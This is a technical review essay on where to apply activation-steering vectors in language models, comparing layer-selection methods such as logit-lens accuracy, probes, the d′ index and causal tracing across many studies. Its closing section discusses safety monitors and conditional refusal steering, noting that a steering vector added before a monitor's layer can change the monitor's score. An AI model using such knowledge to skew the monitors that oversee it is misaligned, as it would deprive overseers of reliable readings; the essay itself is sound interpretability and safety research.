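Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, LN is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and W is the output matrix. Random guessing would score close to zero because the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

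The Linear Accessibility Profile combines this accuracy with two other numbers for each layer. The first, the probe gap, is the accuracy gained when a small trained neural network corrects the activation before it reaches the output matrix. The second is how much the output scores change when the activation gets a tiny random push. It is measured per unit of the push's length, so it tends to fall with depth simply because activations get longer.

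Billa computed the profile in the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B for prompts about arithmetic, geography, sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,"), word forms and analogies. Logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 for all five types and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. For arithmetic, it was still zero at layer 19, then reached 0.26 at layer 21 and 0.69 at layer 23. The tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer, moved the rise two to five layers earlier but did not remove the delay.

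For steering, Billa chose one answer per topic, such as "9" for arithmetic. The direction was the mean difference between prompts with that answer and all the others. Billa added this direction to the other prompts and measured how much the probability of that answer rose. Across layers, the rank correlation between this rise and logit-lens accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the topic. Some correlation is expected because both tend to increase with depth. Controlling for layer number lowered the pooled correlation to 0.51. For geography alone it was 0.37, which is not reliably different from zero.

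### How readable were the early layers?

A logistic regression probe scored above 93 per cent at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including the first, while steering at early layers had no effect. Billa concludes that trained probes are uninformative about where to steer, but 93 per cent may not be a good score. Only 74 of the 620 arithmetic prompts used for steering had the answer "9", so a probe that always predicts "not 9" would be right 88 per cent of the time. Always predicting the more common class would score 90 per cent for geography, 98 per cent for sequences and 99 per cent for the other two topics. If the probes had to separate these same groups, as Billa's description implies, they may have detected very little information about the answer in the early layers.

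The small neural network gives better evidence. It was already 91 per cent correct on sequences at layer 5. However, a network trained on many sequences can learn that Thursday follows Wednesday. If it does, layer 5 needs to contain only the last day in the list, and the answer comes from the network rather than the model.

Billa uses the two accuracies to predict which kind of steering will work:

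| Accuracy with the small network | Logit-lens accuracy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept is not there yet, so no method works |
| High | Low | The mean difference fails, but other methods may work |
| High | High | The mean difference works |

Billa describes the middle case as nonlinear encoding, but the measurement doesn't establish that. The logit lens tests only one linear map, the output matrix. A linear probe with its own weights could read a concept perfectly at a layer where the logit lens scores zero. The middle case shows that the concept is not aligned with the output matrix, but it may still be encoded linearly.

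The profile also predicts which concepts can be steered at all. Billa compared 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, in five models. The rank correlation between a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. When only concepts with accuracy above 0.1 are included, the correlation falls to 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, where 12 concepts remain, but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in three of the other models.

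Some concepts do not fit this pattern. When the concept was whether a number is odd or even, accuracy reached 0.27, but steering raised the answer's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa applied the output matrix to the steering direction itself, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd", so the direction did not point to the answer even though many of the activations did. For geography, accuracy was highest at the last layer, where steering had 0.1 per cent of its maximum effect.

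Gender may not be an exception, because the full results give it an effect of 0.151, the third largest of all the concepts. Billa lists it as an exception with an effect of 0.012, and explains that the word "she" already had a probability of about 0.4. Plant or animal is a clearer exception, with an accuracy of 0.49 and an effect of only 0.038.

### Why measuring one answer token favours late layers

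Billa explains the correlation with an approximation:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

C(h) is the set of output scores that the final rescaling and output matrix would give for an activation h, and d is the steering vector. The change in the scores is C(d), which is large for the target word if d points toward it. This treats d as if it went straight to the output matrix, which is reasonable for a vector added near the end but leaves out everything that twenty later layers could compute from a vector added after layer 5.

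The choice of outcome measure introduces a similar bias. Close to the output, adding a vector that points toward "9" makes "9" more likely whether or not the model's arithmetic has changed, and it would do so even in a sentence about history.

Truthfulness is not tied to one word, and steering it worked best much earlier, at layer 10 of 32, in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep of LLaMA-3.1-8B. In the same model family, Billa found that logit-lens accuracy on factual prompts stays at zero for the first 70 to 80 per cent of the layers. Choosing layers by that accuracy would have excluded all the layers where steering truthfulness works well.

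The results are compatible if a steering vector can affect the output in two ways. It can act directly through the output matrix, which requires the vector to align with the output and works well in late layers. It can also change what later heads and MLPs compute, which requires components that respond to the vector, and fewer of these remain after each layer.

Billa also steered refusal in the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and steering worked from the middle layer onwards. Refusal has no single answer token, so Billa replaced logit-lens accuracy with a probe score based on how well the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. Across the eight layers tested, this score's correlation with steering was 0.945. The result supports probing as a guide to steering but does not test alignment with the output.

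Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested alignment much more directly in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. The models had to choose one of 15 tools, such as a weather or translation service, and write its name. For each tool, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of two or three example requests. The difference between two tools' averages gave a direction for switching from one tool to the other. The researchers compared this direction with an output direction built only from the output-matrix weights of the tools' names.

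In the middle layers of all three models examined in detail, the steering direction switched more calls than the output direction, while at the last layer the output direction switched at least as many. Wu and colleagues then removed the part of the steering direction that lay along the output directions of the 15 tools. At one middle layer per model, steering kept 92 to 100 per cent of its switches. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs of tools still switched. They had picked the middle layers where the two directions differed most, so alignment with the output directions may matter more at other layers, but steering can work without it.

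Steering with the full direction still switched the models between tools most often at the last layer. But a switch is counted by the tool name the model writes, and a last-layer edit to the prompt can only change the first token of that name. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get", such as get_weather and get_news, and last-layer steering never switched any of the eight larger models from one of these tools to another.

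Alignment with the output matters even less at tokens where the model isn't writing its answer. *Line of Sight* (2025) added steering vectors to the image tokens of a vision-language model and found that earlier layers worked better. A vector at an image token can affect the answer only if attention heads carry it to other tokens. Setting the image tokens to zero after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the coherence of the text, so the model had apparently already moved the information elsewhere by then.

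Even when the outcome depends directly on the words, steering in early layers sometimes works. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, to answer in another language. Switching from English to Chinese hardly worked in early layers and worked best at layers 17 to 23. Switching from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and again at layers 17 to 21. The two ranges for Spanish might reflect the indirect and the direct effect, though Srivastav did not test this. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering towards Chinese also worked at layers 4 to 6, so an early layer that fails in one model may work in another.

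### When an edit fades

*Stories in Space* gives the clearest report of later layers undoing an early edit. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes predicted these ratings from the activation at the end of the sentence, which came before the rating question. At layer 9, the probes' typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

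A shift along a probe's weights faded within a few layers when made at that layer alone, but lasted to the output when made across layers 7 to 14. Steering with the mean difference did work at a single layer, and the researchers did not see the same fading. Later layers therefore do not cancel every edit made at one layer, which suggests that the problem was the probe's direction rather than the layer.

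The result for several layers is also hard to explain by correction alone. If the model removes a push within a few layers, it should also remove the last push, at layer 14, well before layer 32. The eight pushes together may have been strong enough, or one of the layers from 10 to 14 may work better than layer 9. Steering each of those layers alone, with the same total push, would help show which explanation is right.

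A probe can also fail to detect a shift that is still present in the model, because later layers may transform the shift into a direction that their own probes do not measure. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector for each layer to improve reasoning. An early vector still changed the activations in later layers, but the change was nearly at right angles to the vectors trained for those layers. Showing that a layer removes an edit therefore requires measuring the whole difference between the steered and unsteered activations.

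### What self-repair can cancel

The idea that later layers compensate for an edit comes from experiments that remove parts of a model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which gave this compensation its name, reports that when one attention layer is disabled during factual recall, another partly makes up for it. The paper also reports that late MLPs lower the score of the token the model currently rates most likely. When an earlier layer supports that token less strongly, these MLPs may lower its score less.

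In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but the score falls by only 0.2 when the researchers replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. The researchers found this kind of repair for many late heads. It was usually incomplete, but it varied so much between tokens that it sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

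Part of the repair happens without any later head or MLP responding. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream's vector shorter, and the final rescaling then enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30 per cent of the repair. Another part comes from a few neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and do less of this when the head is removed.

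Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such neurons do not react to damage at all. They studied true-or-false questions in four models. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers set the signal in those neurons to different strengths λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component supported the correct answer:

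E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the signal in the unedited model and does so less as the signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers chose the components because they write or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91).

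If this is right, counterweights should weaken steering without stopping it. Suppose a push along the signal raises the score for TRUE by 1 and the counterweights subtract 0.6. The net effect is 0.4, and doubling the push doubles it to 0.8. The counterweights respond to the signal regardless of its source, so they also offset 60 per cent of the model's own signal. They could not cancel an edit completely while leaving the model's own version of the concept intact. However, the linear rule holds only within the signal's normal range, and many steering vectors go far beyond it.

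### Early edits that later layers override

An early edit can also fail because the model still has the original information at other tokens. Srivastav's ablations in Qwen 3.5-2B may be an example. Removing the language direction at early or middle layers left 89 per cent of the output characters Chinese, the same as without any edit. Removing it at layer 24, the last, reduced this to 18 per cent. After an earlier ablation, later layers could presumably recompute the language from the Chinese prompt, but there are no layers after 24 to do this.

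Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested the effect of changing activations at a single early layer, even when the replacements are the model's own. They wrote a prompt with ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the task was no longer clear. They then copied the activation at the last token from the correct prompt into the shuffled one.

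When they did this at one early layer and every layer after it, the model always preferred the right answer. Doing it only at the early layer produced 1.4 per cent of that effect in Qwen (layer 7) and −1.5 per cent in Llama (layer 8). Later layers may have overridden the copied activation with information from the shuffled examples, or the last token may not yet contain the task at that depth. A probe at the last token could help distinguish these explanations.

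Shih and colleagues built a steering vector from the outputs of selected attention heads, but it worked in an early layer only when it was very large. In Qwen, it produced 54 per cent of the full effect at 77 times the length of the natural difference between the two prompts. In Llama, it produced 82 per cent at 26 times the natural length. At the natural length, it produced less than 2 per cent in both models. In Qwen, three other directions of the same large size, including one for a different task, worked slightly better than the intended one, so a strong push in an early layer may not be specific to the concept.

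A probe can separate two groups even when the difference between them is tiny, but later layers may hardly respond to a vector that small. Billa added mean differences without rescaling them, so steering may have failed at some early layers of Gemma-2-2B because the vectors were too small.

A small edit at one layer can still persist through many later layers. Shih and colleagues also trained models to track a puzzle's state by writing it down after every move. At layer 12, they changed only the part of the activation that encoded one hidden bit of the state, leaving the written text as it was. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases in the first version of the puzzle and 91 per cent in the second, compared with about 2 per cent after equally constrained edits elsewhere in the activation. In the first version, blocking one attention connection at layer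 22 removed 94 per cent of the effect, so the edit had lasted about ten layers before an attention head read it.

Steering several layers, a common remedy for edits that fade, doesn't always help. *First-Order Steering* (2026) compared steering one layer with steering all layers to elicit analogies, bullet points or sophisticated language. Steering all layers raised average adherence from 64.7 to 81.2 per cent in Qwen and from 32.0 to 34.3 per cent in Gemma, but lowered it from 42.5 to 35.4 per cent in Mistral.

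### When the probe reads the wording

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. *Encoded but Not Decoded*, by Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), tests whether models can identify who is supposed to act in sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is to leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is. The 48 sentences, in English, Chinese and German, are split evenly between the two kinds.

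On the "promised" type, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25 per cent of direct questions correctly, but a probe could identify the right person with 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers steered with both the probe weights and the mean difference, at the layer and tokens where the probe worked best, using strengths of up to five standard deviations in either direction. Steering did not correct any of the 18 wrong answers on the "promised" type or make any of the 14 right answers on the "told" type wrong.

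The probe may have been detecting the verb rather than who leaves. The person who leaves is always the first one named in "promised" sentences and the second in "told" sentences, so the verb alone is enough for a perfect score. To check this, Lu and colleagues tested the probe on verbs missing from its training data. In Qwen3-14B Instruct, accuracy on the "promised" type barely changed, from 0.958 to 0.944. In all six smaller models, including the one they steered, it fell by at least 0.30 at the probe's best layer. If the probe was detecting a trace of the verb at later words, changing that trace need not change the answer, especially if the model answers by picking the nearest name.

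Patching did change answers. Lu and colleagues took the activations at both names and at the verb "leave" from another sentence and copied them into a sentence that the model had got wrong. They subtracted the success rate of copies from sentences that the model had also got wrong, to allow for general disturbance. The difference peaked at these layers:

| Model | Probe-best layer | Patching-best layer | Difference in success rate |
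|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruct | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

Patching worked best at or near the probe's best layer in the two base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, but ten layers later in the two instruction-tuned models. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves the information into a usable form at a later layer. This result is preliminary because the study used only four models and so few sentences.

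Steering failed at layer 16, but patching in the same model worked best at layer 26, where the researchers did not steer. The failure may be due to the choice of layer, so it is weak evidence about the direction. The researchers also did not report steering Qwen3-14B, the only model whose probe passed the test with new verbs.

Patching and steering also changed different things. A patch replaces the whole activation at three tokens, including any information about the names, the verb and the model's progress towards an answer. Steering changes one number per token, the position along the chosen direction. In this study, the copied activations came from a sentence of the same type, in which the same person leaves. The two sentences therefore had the same label, so their activations should differ little along the direction that separates the labels. The patch probably corrected the answers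 by changing something else, such as a feature that distinguishes sentences the model processes successfully from those it does not.

Even when a patch and a steering direction target the same concept, the share of the patch's effect that lies along that direction varies. Wu and colleagues patched the full difference between two requests for different tools, then only the part along the steering direction. Across 29 layers from five models, the second patch produced between 30 and 84 per cent of the full effect. When a patch works at an early layer and steering fails there, the concept may be spread over several directions, or later layers may be computing it from something else in the copied activation. Merin's experiment with capital cities separated these possibilities, because patching only the dimensions that distinguish the countries worked nearly as well as patching everything.

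## Choosing where to intervene

A developer who wants to steer a model has to choose a layer before knowing which of these mechanisms applies. Steering at every layer would usually show where it works, but this takes a lot of compute. Methods that need less compute score each layer from its activations, rely on a typical depth, or trace which layers carry the information. A fair comparison of these methods needs both the recovered share and the number of steered runs, where one run means steering a full set of prompts at one layer and one strength.

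### What a full sweep costs

*Sweep Less, Steer More*, by Nishkal Hundia, Navita Goyal and colleagues, covers five behaviours in three models, including sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). The researchers steered at each of 22 layers with five strengths, or 110 runs per behaviour and model. When the model writes free text, each run covers 32 validation prompts, so one sweep produces 3,520 answers. A judge model then scores every answer twice, once for the behaviour and once for fluency.

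Even a full sweep can pick the wrong layer. Hundia and colleagues' multiple-choice tests had 50 validation questions, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Several layers will usually score too close to tell apart, and the highest of 110 scores is probably partly due to luck. Testing the chosen setting on new questions, as they did, corrects the score but doesn't show whether another layer was really better.

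Raj shortens the sweep by splitting it into two stages. He first tests every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then tests the nine layers centred on the best one at eight strengths from −2 to +2. In a 32-layer model, this takes 64 runs plus 54 new ones, compared with 256 for every layer at every strength. This method can miss a layer that works only at strengths other than −1 and +1 if it is more than four layers from the best layer in the first stage.

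An optimiser can also use earlier results to choose each trial. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues did this for 20 concepts in three models in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), with 50 trials per search. On average, a search needed 13.7 trials to reach 95 per cent of its best score. Limiting the search to 15 layers reduced this to 8.2. The researchers chose those layers by comparing pairs of prompts with opposite instructions. A layer ranked high if the differences between the paired activations at the last prompt token pointed in similar directions.

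Any shorter list of layers would make a search faster, so the better evidence for this shortlist is that the final score, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed by only 0.16 points on average. But the shortlist clearly lowered the score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. A real search would also take longer than 8.2 trials, because the user doesn't know the best score in advance and so can't tell when the search has reached 95 per cent of it.

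Sometimes researchers find no useful layer. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of vector meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt, at every layer in up to 36 models from 14 families. The results varied widely, and some families showed no improvement even after an extensive search over the other settings.

### The discriminability index

Hundia and colleagues avoid most of the sweep by ranking layers with the discriminability index d′. They first compute each training activation's position along the mean difference:

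κ = 2(a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

Here a is the activation, v is the mean difference and μ is the midpoint between the two class averages. On this scale, examples without the behaviour average −1 and examples with it average +1. Then

d′ = |mean(κ₊) − mean(κ₋)| / √(½(var(κ₊) + var(κ₋)))

where κ₊ and κ₋ are the positions of the two classes. The numerator is always 2, so d′ depends only on how widely the examples scatter. If the standard deviations at one layer are 0.6 and 0.8, the average variance is (0.36 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.5, and d′ = 2 / 0.71 = 2.8. If both are 0.4 at another layer, d′ = 5.

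Unlike AUROC, d′ has no ceiling. If κ is normally distributed in each class, the two layers in this example would have AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.9998. For three of the five behaviours, the highest d′ was between 5 and 10, where AUROC would be almost exactly 1. The index can therefore rank layers whose ordinary probe scores are almost identical. It also needs no extra passes through the model, since it uses the same activations as the steering vector calculation.

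Hundia and colleagues then steered only at the layer with the highest d′, or at the best of the top three, with five strengths each. The table gives the median recovered share:

| Task and source of the steering vector | Top layer (5 runs) | Top three layers (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
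| Free text, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

The index measures how well a layer separates the two classes, so these results are evidence against a strong version of the mismatch, in which separability would not help predict where steering works.

However, they apply only to layers 10 to 31. This range leaves out the first ten layers of both the 32-layer Llama model and the 42-layer Gemma model. It also leaves out Gemma's last ten layers, where a leftover copy of the concept would be most likely to distort the index. Hundia and colleagues did not compare their choices with random layers from the same range, so part of the recovered share may come from the range itself.

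Some results were much worse than the medians. When the vector came from the last token of the answer, the layers with the highest d′ in Qwen3.5-9B were 24 to 30 for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy, but steering worked best at layers 14 to 18. The three layers with the highest d′ recovered only 33, 17 and 29 per cent of the gain, respectively. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, truthfulness was also easy to read in late layers but hard to steer there.

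Values of d′ cannot be compared between ways of building the vector. Vectors built from the last token before the answer had the highest d′, at 16 to 29, while vectors averaged over the answer never exceeded 6.9. Yet the averaged vectors were more reliable for choosing a single layer.

*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo et al., 2026) reports worse results for choosing layers by separability. One of its baselines scores each layer by the variance between the classes divided by the total variance along the steering direction. For classes of equal size, this ratio is d′² / (d′² + 4), so it ranks layers in the same order as d′ if both use the same activations. Choosing one layer this way did worse than choosing at random in three of five models. The margin was only 0.3 points in two of them, but in Qwen2.5-3B the average probability of the target answer was 61.1 per cent, compared with 63.9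 for random layers and 64.3 without steering.

The two studies may disagree because Nguyen and colleagues steered every layer with the same multiplier, while Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at each layer. Using the same multiplier everywhere can make a good layer look ineffective.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a different score: the length of the shortest network that connects the difference vectors of all the training pairs. If the class averages stay the same but the pairs vary more, this score rises while d′ falls, so the two scores can lead to opposite choices of layer. They argue that existing scores don't measure how far the difference vectors spread out. But their method worked better when they rescaled all the vectors to the same length. That version beat LayerNavigator, an earlier selection method, in 10 of 15 comparisons and lost 4, while the version that keeps the lengths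 won 7 and lost 7.

*Selective Steering* (2026) uses a simpler test, keeping only the layers where the two classes' average projections have opposite signs. The test doesn't rank the layers that pass.

### Logit-lens accuracy and fixed depth

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa recommends steering where the logit lens most often gives the correct answer. In Gemma-2-2B, this recovered at least 99.7 per cent of the best effect for four of five kinds of prompt, but only 0.1 per cent for geography, where it pointed to the last layer instead of layer 22. Excluding the last layer from the choice solves the problem, as a second comparison shows:

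| Prompts | Best logit-lens accuracy, last layer excluded | Always layer 24 | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 92% | 87% |
| Geography | 100% | 79% | 40% |
| Word forms | 99.6% | 99.6% | Not reported |
| Analogies | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

Always steering at layer 24, without measuring anything, recovers at least 79 per cent. Much of the logit lens's success in this model therefore comes from selecting a late layer, which suits an outcome measured on a single answer token. The probe did much worse, but it was so accurate at every layer that tiny differences in accuracy determined the choice of layer.

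The logit lens adds only about 10 per cent to the computation of an ordinary forward pass. But it requires a known answer token, and Hundia and colleagues point out that behaviours such as sycophancy don't have one.

Choosing a layer by fixed depth takes even less work. Wang and colleagues recommend layers between 0.48 and 0.74 of the way through the model, where 0 is the first layer and 1 the last. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, these are layers 15 to 22. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering truthfulness at layer 18, near the middle of this band, had only 26 per cent of the effect of steering at layer 10 (0.117 versus 0.455).

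Other results also fall outside the band. On the same scale, steering worked best at around 0.42 for the behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues tested in Llama 2 7B Chat, and at 0.96 for sequences in Gemma-2-2B. In Hundia and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, all but one of the best layers in Llama and Qwen were between 0.35 and 0.58.

Steering at the middle layer, a common choice, works no better. Billa tried to make two models answer "Paris" where the correct answer was "London". Steering at the middle layer changed nothing in the examples from either model. Steering at layer 22 of 26 made Gemma-2-2B continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", and steering at layer 13 of 16 had a similar effect on OLMo-2-1B.

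*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B at 41 per cent of its depth because the results were better there than at 62.5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this depth after seeing the results. They were also looking for a layer where the model visibly recovers from steering, which need not be the layer where steering is strongest. A search can reasonably start at a typical depth, but it is still needed because the best depth varies so much between concepts.

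### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a way to find the layers that carry a fact. Suppose a model completes "Paris is located in" with "France". Adding noise to the tokens of "Paris" makes "France" unlikely. Researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. ROME, a method that changes a fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP, edits a layer chosen using average tracing results.

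In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues checked whether tracing predicts where such edits succeed. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then used ROME to replace each with a false one at nine layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success. Adding the tracing result for each fact and layer raised this to 94.8 per cent.

That comparison had little variation for tracing to explain. Edits scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably came from that layer. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Across all of them, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

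Tracing results were most closely related to editing success when the goal was to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject, as in tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model accumulates over many others. If so, the layers that normally carry a fact may not be the best ones to change. Wang and Veitch similarly found that trained edits to attention heads often worked even when the heads were chosen at random.

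These experiments changed weights to alter facts, so they are only indirect evidence about steering with added vectors. Siu and colleagues' method for refusal shows that a causal test can find a good steering layer when the test applies the actual edit. Causal tracing instead restores information that the model already had, which differs from replacing it with something new.

### A procedure for choosing a layer

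Suppose a developer wants to make a 32-layer chat model less sycophantic. The first step is to define success by what the model writes, which here means that it stops endorsing false claims but still agrees with true ones. The test prompts need to include both kinds of claim, or a vector that suppresses all agreement would look successful.

The developer can then shortlist the three layers with the highest d′, using the average over written answers. It also makes sense to include three evenly spaced earlier layers, because concepts often stay readable in layers after steering has stopped working. If the behaviour is tied to particular words, the developer may also find a late layer worth testing by using the logit lens. At each layer, steering with the mean difference is a better default than steering with probe weights, which could make a good layer look bad.

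The developer then chooses the strength of the change at each layer. To do this, they set one limit for all layers on K, Sadeghi and Becker's measure of side effects, which is the average change in next-token predictions on neutral text. For small pushes, K grows roughly with the square of the strength, so if K is 0.001 at a strength of 1, it will be about 0.004 at a strength of 2. A few trials per layer are therefore enough to find the strength that reaches the limit, and the model doesn't have to write any answers.

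The model then writes answers at that strength and at half of it, since a stronger push can work less well. With six layers, two strengths and 32 prompts, this takes 384 answers, about a ninth as many as the full sweep by Hundia and colleagues.

A small K on neutral text does not guarantee fluent answers, so fluency needs a separate check. In one example from Hundia and colleagues, strong steering towards corrigibility made Gemma repeat "What's gonna make it even better?" over and over, and the judge still scored the answer 3 on a scale from −5 to 5. They kept a setting only if more than 28 of its 32 answers were at least somewhat fluent.

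At the best layer, the developer should also steer with random directions, scaled to produce the same K. A direction that was no better than random would beat all of 19 random ones only 1 time in 20, so if the real direction does this, it helps rule out general disturbance as the cause. If steering fails at every layer, training a vector at one or two of them is a better next step than concluding that the model can't be steered.

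Steering several neighbouring layers together may help, but this needs to be tested separately. When Nguyen and colleagues went from steering one layer to three, chosen by LayerNavigator, the average probability of the target answer rose from 81.3 to 86.4 per cent in Llama-3-8B but fell from 83.4 to 81.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B. They applied the full vector at each layer, so adding layers also increased the total strength of the edit. Dividing the strength among the layers and repeating the comparison would separate the effect of spreading the edit from the effect of strengthening it.

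The last step is to compare the answers that the model writes to new prompts with the chosen setting and without steering. With 100 prompts for each version and success rates near 50 per cent, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, or less if both versions answer the same prompts, so an improvement of 10 points could still be noise. If nothing on the shortlist proves useful, a full sweep becomes worth running.

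### Monitoring at one layer and steering at another

A monitor only has to read a concept, so the developer can choose its layer by its accuracy on held-out examples. An intervention has to change the output, so the developer can choose its layer separately, by measuring the effect on behaviour.

A layer that works for steering may also be a poor place for a monitor. Hundia and colleagues tested whether they could tell if a model's answer shows a behaviour from the activation's position along the steering direction, at the layer with the highest d′. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In multiple-choice tests, the correlation was at least 0.92 for three behaviours. It was only 0.30 for survival instinct in Llama, although steering at that layer raised accuracy from 46 to 78 per cent, as high as at any other layer. In free text, the results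 were inconsistent however they built the vector.

Conditional activation steering separates the two tasks by design. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Their method uses two kinds of vector. A condition vector c detects harmful prompts, and a behaviour vector v causes refusal:

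h′ = h + f · αv

The switch f is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 otherwise. To set f, the method measures how closely the activation at one layer aligns with c and compares the result with a threshold. It does this once, while the model processes the prompt. If f is 1, the method adds v at the behaviour layers for every token the model then generates.

The condition vector comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, averaged over all their tokens. The behaviour vector comes from comparing refusals with compliant replies to the same harmless instructions. The method therefore uses one direction to detect harmfulness and another to steer refusal.

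Lee and colleagues also choose the layers separately. For the condition, an automatic search finds the layer and threshold that best classify the training prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, a 32-layer model, it chose layer 7. For the behaviour, they searched by hand for layers and strengths that produce refusals. The table gives the share of 450 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts that each model refused:

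| Model | No steering (harmful / harmless) | Always steered | Steered on condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |

These figures also help locate the errors. When the behaviour vector is always on, Hermes refuses 98 per cent of harmful prompts. If the condition is equally likely to be met whether or not the model would have refused anyway, a refusal rate of 83.3 per cent means that the condition was met for about 81 per cent of harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, the same calculation gives about 1.5 per cent. Most of the remaining failures in Hermes therefore come from the monitor, and a better steering layer would hardly help. Danube still answers 23 per cent of harmful prompts under constant steering, so its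 intervention needs improvement too.

Lee and colleagues did not test the behaviour vector at the condition's layer, so their results don't show how much using separate layers helps. Separate layers do let a developer combine several conditions, such as hate speech and requests for legal advice, and check each at the layer that detects it best. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes later methods with a similar division, including SafeSwitch, where a probe turns on refusal control only when needed.

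If a monitor keeps running during a steered answer, a steering vector added before the monitor's layer can change the monitor's score even though the input is the same. Lee and colleagues avoid this by checking the prompt before steering begins. A continuous monitor would need a threshold set on steered text, or a second pass over the answer with steering turned off.
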